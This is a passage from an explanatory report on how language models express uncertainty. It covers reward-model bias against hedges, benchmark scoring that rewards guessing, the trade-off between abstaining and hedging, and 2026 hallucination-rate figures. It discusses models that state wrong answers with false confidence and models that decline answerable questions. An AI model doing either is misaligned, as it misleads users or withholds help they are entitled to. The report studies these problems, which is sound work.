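| Wrong answers stated with certainty | 76% | 86% |
| Right answers with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

Unnecessary hedges did more damage at first, but people recovered completely once the wording became reliable, while those who had seen false certainty did not fully recover. They became slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, all of which were wrong, so they had partly lost their ability to use the wording as a guide. The groups were small, the test lasted one session and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the finding of lasting harm needs a larger test.

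### Raters and reward models that mark down doubt

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the first-person hedge improved people's accuracy the most but also made them less willing to use the system. A company that judged its chatbot by how many users came back could easily remove the wording that helped users most.

The same preference can affect a model through its training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the language model's training. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained this way used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, while earlier versions of the models did the opposite.

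They traced this to the preference data, where raters were biased against expressions of doubt. In four datasets used to train an open reward model, such expressions appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Raters did not prefer expressions of certainty either, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

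The difference is small, and it may not all be due to the hedges. Writers and models probably hedge more when their answers are poor, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers because they were poor, not because they were hedged. One of the four datasets is also labelled synthetic, so some of the choices may not have come from people.

The reward model itself gave a clearer result, because Zhou and colleagues could change the wording and keep everything else the same. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

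*One Bias After Another* (2026) shows that the problem persists in reward models. When it added expressions of uncertainty to answers, every reward model tested preferred wrong answers without a hedge to wrong answers with one. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it by 22.6% on average. A language model trained on such scores would learn to leave out hedges even when its answer was wrong.

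There is less recent evidence about people. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which raters overestimated how factual assertive answers were. This bias is more serious than a dislike of hedges because it affects the factual judgments raters are supposed to provide. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that the site's users may favour confident answers over cautious ones of similar quality, but doesn't measure the effect.

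Rewarding every hedge would replace one bias with another. *One Bias After Another* defines a better order, from highest score to lowest: a plain right answer, a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. Its correction made the reward models score hedges more favourably overall. They still scored plain wording higher where they had already ranked the answers correctly, but now scored the hedge higher where they had ranked them wrongly.

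## Abstain or answer with a hedge: proposals from OpenAI and Google

Language models sound too sure partly because raters and reward models penalize expressions of doubt, and partly because most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose changing the scoring so that a model does better by abstaining when it is likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues, from Google and Tel Aviv University, argue that abstaining loses too many right answers and that the model should answer with a hedge instead.

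### Why guessing wins on most benchmarks

If a benchmark scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, a model that always guesses will score higher than one that knows the same facts but sometimes says "I don't know."

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Nine of them mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with a false detail. The researchers doubt that another hallucination test would help much, because a model that does well on it by abstaining would lose points on the others.

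In a blog post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI models from 2025 and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The last three rows of the table show what the models would have scored per 100 questions if each error had lost them points.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
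| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |
| Score with 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just 0.05 points per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. But GPT-5-thinking-mini wasn't cautious enough either. It was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, so with a penalty of one point per error, it would have scored higher by declining every question.

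### What a guess costs under a penalty

The proposed remedy is to add an instruction to each question. It asks the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and explains the scoring: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

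This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so guessing raises the expected score only above the stated threshold. The table applies the rule to two possible answers about the architect: 1961, which has a 60% chance of being right, and 1958, which has a 10% chance.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Average score for "1961" | Average score for "1958" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
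| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | −2.60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −8.00 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the model should answer 1961, and at 0.75 it should say "I don't know". (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the penalties in the main benchmarks, rather than in special tests for hallucination, and stating the confidence threshold in the instructions. If the threshold is hidden, heavy penalties favor cautious models and light ones favor bold models, so developers will argue about which penalty is fair. Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to any of these penalties.

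With a stated threshold, testers can also check a model's confidence without asking it for percentages. They can raise t from 0.5 to 0.9 and see whether the model answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them right. The paper calls this behavioral calibration.

The rule still has only three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". "Probably 1961" earns no more than "1961", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real answers can also hedge, leave out details or ask a question. Their rule is still closely related to a score for hedges. If one multiplies all the points by 1 − t and averages over every threshold from 0 to 1, a model that answers whenever its confidence q is above t earns q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. These scores are exactly half the rewards that RLCR gives for a stated confidence of q. A model that has learned when to decline at every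 threshold has therefore learned the same thing as a model that states accurate percentages.

Both schemes assume the model has a good estimate of p. A penalty encourages the model to use whatever estimate it has, but can't identify which of its answers are wrong.

### The right answers that abstention throws away

Yona and colleagues argue that, because of this missing knowledge, a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds many right answers. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong when it answers all of them. Its confidence is well calibrated but often similar for right and wrong answers. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, is 0.71, at the low end of the range they found in published results. The model then declines any question where its confidence is below a threshold. To cut errors from 25% to 5%, it has to discard 52% of its right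 answers.

Out of 100 questions, the model at first answers 75 correctly and 25 incorrectly. Once it can abstain, it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and declines 59 questions, 39 of which it would have answered correctly. About 12% of the 41 answers it still gives are wrong. These figures assume that the 5% error rate is a share of all questions. That assumption fits the published numbers, because with bell-shaped confidence scores and an AUROC of 0.71, it implies that the model loses 52% of its right answers.

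Yona and colleagues call the lost answers a utility tax. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the published range, the tax is still about 28%. It falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they describe as far above what any reported method achieves on questions that depend on knowledge.

OpenAI's comparison of two of its models seems to contradict this, but because the models are different, it doesn't show how many right answers either would lose by becoming more cautious. GPT-5-thinking-mini made 49 fewer errors per 100 questions than o4-mini and gave only two fewer right answers. The starting points differ too, and a model that gets three-quarters of its answers wrong can withhold many hopeless guesses while losing few right answers. The loss grows as a model tries to remove the errors that look most like its right answers.

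The share of right answers lost therefore depends on the starting error rate and the target as well as on the AUROC. With the same bell-shaped scores and an AUROC of 0.71, a model that starts with a 10% error rate and has a target of 5% would lose about 22% of its right answers, compared with 52% in the simulation. The simulation is a good illustration of why calibration isn't enough, but its 52% figure doesn't apply to every model.

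Yona and colleagues also cite results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, where most leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. A few declined often, including on questions they could have answered correctly, and none combined high accuracy with few errors. They recommend that anyone who claims to have reduced hallucinations publish the whole curve of right answers against errors. Readers can't tell from a single pair of numbers whether a model has become better at recognizing its errors or merely more reluctant to answer.

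### Calling only confident errors hallucinations

The alternative is to give the doubtful answers with a hedge. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. To avoid errors, it would have to decline all 100 and lose the 60 right answers, because it can't tell them from the other 40. If it answers without hedging, it states 40 wrong answers confidently. If it hedges all 100, the user gets the 60 right answers and a warning on the 40 wrong ones.

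Yona and colleagues therefore propose defining a hallucination as a confident error, meaning false information given without an appropriate qualification. "I think it was 1961, but I'm not certain" would not be a hallucination even if the architect was born in 1964. They compare such a hedged answer to a doctor's working hypothesis, which patients can accept as long as the doctor doesn't present it as a diagnosis.

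The hedge has to be faithful, so a model can't avoid hallucinating just by putting "I think" before everything. An error that the model repeats in every sample still counts as a hallucination, although the paper calls it an honest mistake that only better knowledge can remove.

OpenAI's researchers define hallucination inconsistently. In their paper, Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, regardless of tone. In their blog post, they define it as a case in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", but then treat the error rate on SimpleQA as the hallucination rate. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% of the questions wrong, and it may have hedged some of those answers. If so, its hallucination rate by the blog post's definition is lower than 26%.

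The choice of definition matters because developers publish the resulting error rate and try to lower it. If every false answer counts, a developer can lower the rate by teaching the model more facts or by making it decline more often. If only confident errors count, the developer can also lower it by adding hedges, which is probably easier. A developer who uses the narrower definition should therefore report both the share of answers that are wrong and the share that are wrong without a hedge. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the rate fell because the model made fewer errors or because it hedged more of them.

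### Whether the hedge helps someone who acts on the answer

Suppose a user wants to put the architect's birth year on a plaque. If a right year is worth B to the user and a wrong one costs L, acting on the answer makes sense only when

p > L/(B + L)

This is the same rule as in Kalai and colleagues' exam, with the ratio L/B as the penalty. But when a model abstains, the developer has chosen one threshold for everyone, whereas a hedged answer lets each user apply their own. A historian who plans to look up the birth record anyway gains a useful lead and loses almost nothing if 1961 is wrong. Someone about to pay for a bronze plaque should want much more than 60% confidence.

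That is the best argument for hedging, but it holds only if the user understands roughly how doubtful the answer is and acts accordingly. If the date is wrong, a person who reads "I think 1961" and orders the plaque is as badly off as one who read "1961", even though the hedged answer was offered as a hypothesis.

Kim and colleagues' experiment with hedged medical answers allows a rough comparison between hedging and abstaining, if we treat the people who saw no AI answers as the ones whose model abstained. When the system was right, people who saw a first-person hedge answered correctly 11.3 percentage points more often than people without AI. When it was wrong, they did so 12.7 points less often. A hedged answer therefore beats no answer only if

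11.3 × p > 12.7 × (1 − p), so p > 0.53

In that setting, hedging would have been better than abstaining for 1961, at 60%, but not for 1964 or 1958. The cutoff could easily be different elsewhere, since the participants answered yes-or-no questions and could search the internet, and the hedges were attached at random. But the result suggests that there is a level of confidence below which a hedged guess does more harm than "I don't know", so the two proposals may suit different answers. A model could state what it is sure of, hedge what is more likely right than not, and otherwise decline to answer or offer only leads.

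### Three objections and their replies

One of three objections that Yona and colleagues discuss is that their proposal could draw effort away from making models more accurate. They reply that faithful hedging complements knowledge and that developers already have strong reasons to build knowledgeable models. They also see plenty of room for simple gains in accuracy in newer areas, such as understanding images. Their reply is convincing about research budgets, but it doesn't answer the worry that the definition could let a company report progress on hallucinations without any gain in accuracy.

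Another objection is that users prefer confident answers. The reply is that hedging is meant for factual claims, not for fiction or brainstorming, and that a model can mark one doubtful date or line of code without softening a whole page. Such local hedges would be less annoying, but researchers have found that raters and reward models penalize hedges in factual answers too, so a model trained on those preferences may lose even its local hedges.

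The strongest challenge comes from researchers who think that models already contain a representation of what is true, and that better probes will find it. If they are right, the AUROC will rise, the tax will shrink and models can decline the questions they would get wrong. Yona and colleagues doubt that one representation covers every rare fact, and note that probes for truthfulness often fail on new kinds of questions. They also cite an experiment that trained models to confess their faults. The training worked for deliberate violations of safety rules but not for hallucinations, which a model can't confess if it has no way of recognizing them.

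The evidence on probes is more mixed than this suggests. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes detected some of the repeated errors that sampling misses, but not reliably enough for a model to abstain without withholding many correct answers. Faithful hedging would leave out this information because it is designed to reflect only the model's consistency. A developer with a reliable probe would have good reason to let it influence the hedge.

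Training examples that teach a model to hedge faithfully are hard to collect, because the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows, and training changes what it knows. An example can therefore teach the model to doubt a fact it has since learned, or to answer confidently when it doesn't know the fact. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox. They also warn that later training to follow instructions tends to make a model overconfident and may erase a useful signal it had before.

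### When an agent should search

Yona and colleagues argue that a model's signal of uncertainty becomes more important when the model can search the web. An agent with search can look up facts the model doesn't contain, but then something has to decide when to search, when to stop, and what to believe if a website contradicts the model.

A simple calculation shows what the first of these decisions requires. Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, let s be the chance of getting the right answer after a search, and let c be the cost of searching on the same scale. The agent should search when

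s − c > p

With s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, searching is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.8. The agent should look up the architect, where p is 0.6, but not the capital of France. Without an estimate of p, it can only follow a fixed rule, such as searching whenever a question contains a name. According to studies that Yona and colleagues cite, current search agents use their tools far more than they need to.

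If searching takes almost no time or money, an agent might as well always search, and this part of the argument is much weaker. The agent still has to weigh what it finds. If a museum's website gives 1964, a model with little confidence in 1961 should probably accept the correction, while a model with strong grounds for 1961 should look for another source. A search may also find nothing, and Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary right-or-wrong scoring then still rewards guessing.

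Yona and colleagues want tests of agents to penalize poor control even when the final answer is right. An agent would lose points for looking up something it already knew, or for giving up a well-founded belief because of a bad source. At present, an agent that always searches can get a low hallucination rate because its search engine is good, and its poor control shows only when the search engine fails.

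However, the calculation depends on the chance that the answer is right, and faithful uncertainty gives only the chance that the model would repeat it. If a model has learned a wrong birth year and gives it every time, its intrinsic confidence is 1. In a chat, this makes the error no worse than before, but in an agent it prevents the search that could have corrected the error. An agent therefore needs calibrated confidence to decide when to search, and this is harder to get than faithful confidence.

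### What developers ask their models to say

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents on how their models should behave, including how they should handle uncertainty. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec recommends "I think" and "I don't know" over percentages and treats expressing uncertainty as a matter of honesty. Under the spec, the assistant should be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, and it misleads the user by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding of the truth. By that standard, a model that gives an answer such as "1961" without a hedge, despite good evidence of its own doubt, comes close to misleading the user. Users and developers can override the rule only with an explicit instruction.

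The same document also warns against needless caution. If someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it calls for a plain yes and counts "This is a complex question" as a violation. In their blog post, Kalai and colleagues cite the Model Spec for the view that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. That view allows both abstaining and hedging.

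OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 version added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false premises in a question. The October 2026 version, presented in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organizes the rules around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The October version also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, so the 2025 advice on wording may no longer reflect OpenAI's approach.

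Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. This combines calibration and faithfulness, the two standards Yona and colleagues separate. The constitution differs from OpenAI's Model Spec more in method than in aim. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to shape character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. A rule about when to write "I think" is easier to test, but a general commitment to honesty may carry over better to cases no rule covers.

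Neither document shows how models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A model can report its uncertainty only if training has given it a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be wrong, and the written rules don't provide one.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

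The most widely cited recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis. Its hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out the questions that a model answers correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

On this measure, the 2025 SimpleQA results would give GPT-5-thinking-mini a rate of 26/78, or 33%, and o4-mini a rate of 75/76, or 99%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. It differs from both the share of the model's answers that are wrong and the share of all questions it gets wrong.

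The blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) lists the rates of five models in June. The last row of the table gives a newer figure from Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026).

| Model | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | June 2026 | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 36% |
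| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 28% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 4.2% |

In June, GPT-5.5 declined only about one in seven of the questions it failed to answer correctly, while for GLM-5.2 the share was nearly three-quarters. The November figure, in the last row, comes from a new version of the test and is not strictly comparable with the others, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones. The gap is so large, though, that these changes are unlikely to explain all of it.

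Voss reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, unreleased at the time, had the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. If Carbon got exactly 45% of the questions right, it got about 2.3% wrong and declined roughly 53%, so about 95% of the answers it gave were right. If its accuracy was higher, the share of wrong answers would be smaller.

This is some evidence against Yona and colleagues' conjecture that models can't separate their errors from their knowledge well enough to avoid losing many right answers. How strong the evidence is depends on how many questions Carbon would have got right if it had been made to guess. If it would have got 60% right, its caution removed a quarter of its right answers and about 94% of its wrong ones. With the bell-shaped scores used above, that takes an AUROC of about 0.94, well above the published range of 0.70 to 0.85.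 If it would have got 80% right, its caution removed 44% of its right answers, and an AUROC of about 0.83 would be enough. A test that made the model answer every question would show which figure is closer to the truth and supply the curve that Yona and colleagues ask for.

Leaderboards have also begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues wanted. In the version of its main index that Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of a model's total and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. If the second part is simply 1 minus the hallucination rate, one can work out when a guess pays. For a model with an accuracy of a that declines a share d of all questions, another guess raises the score only if

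p > (1 − a) ÷ (2 × (1 − a)² + d)

A model that answers 45% of questions correctly and declines almost all the rest should guess when it has more than about a 49% chance of being right. A model with the same accuracy that never declines should start by withholding every answer with less than about a 91% chance of being right. The threshold under this rule depends on the model's other answers, so instructions could not state it in advance, as they can in the exam that Kalai and colleagues propose. But the rule does make some abstentions score higher than a guess on a ranking that developers care about.

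The other 85% of the index consists of programming, science, office work and hard exam questions, where declining may still get no credit. Artificial Analysis has a separate index of models that make decisions, which uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That exam was one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for "I don't know" in 2025, but the multiple-choice version now includes an option to decline.
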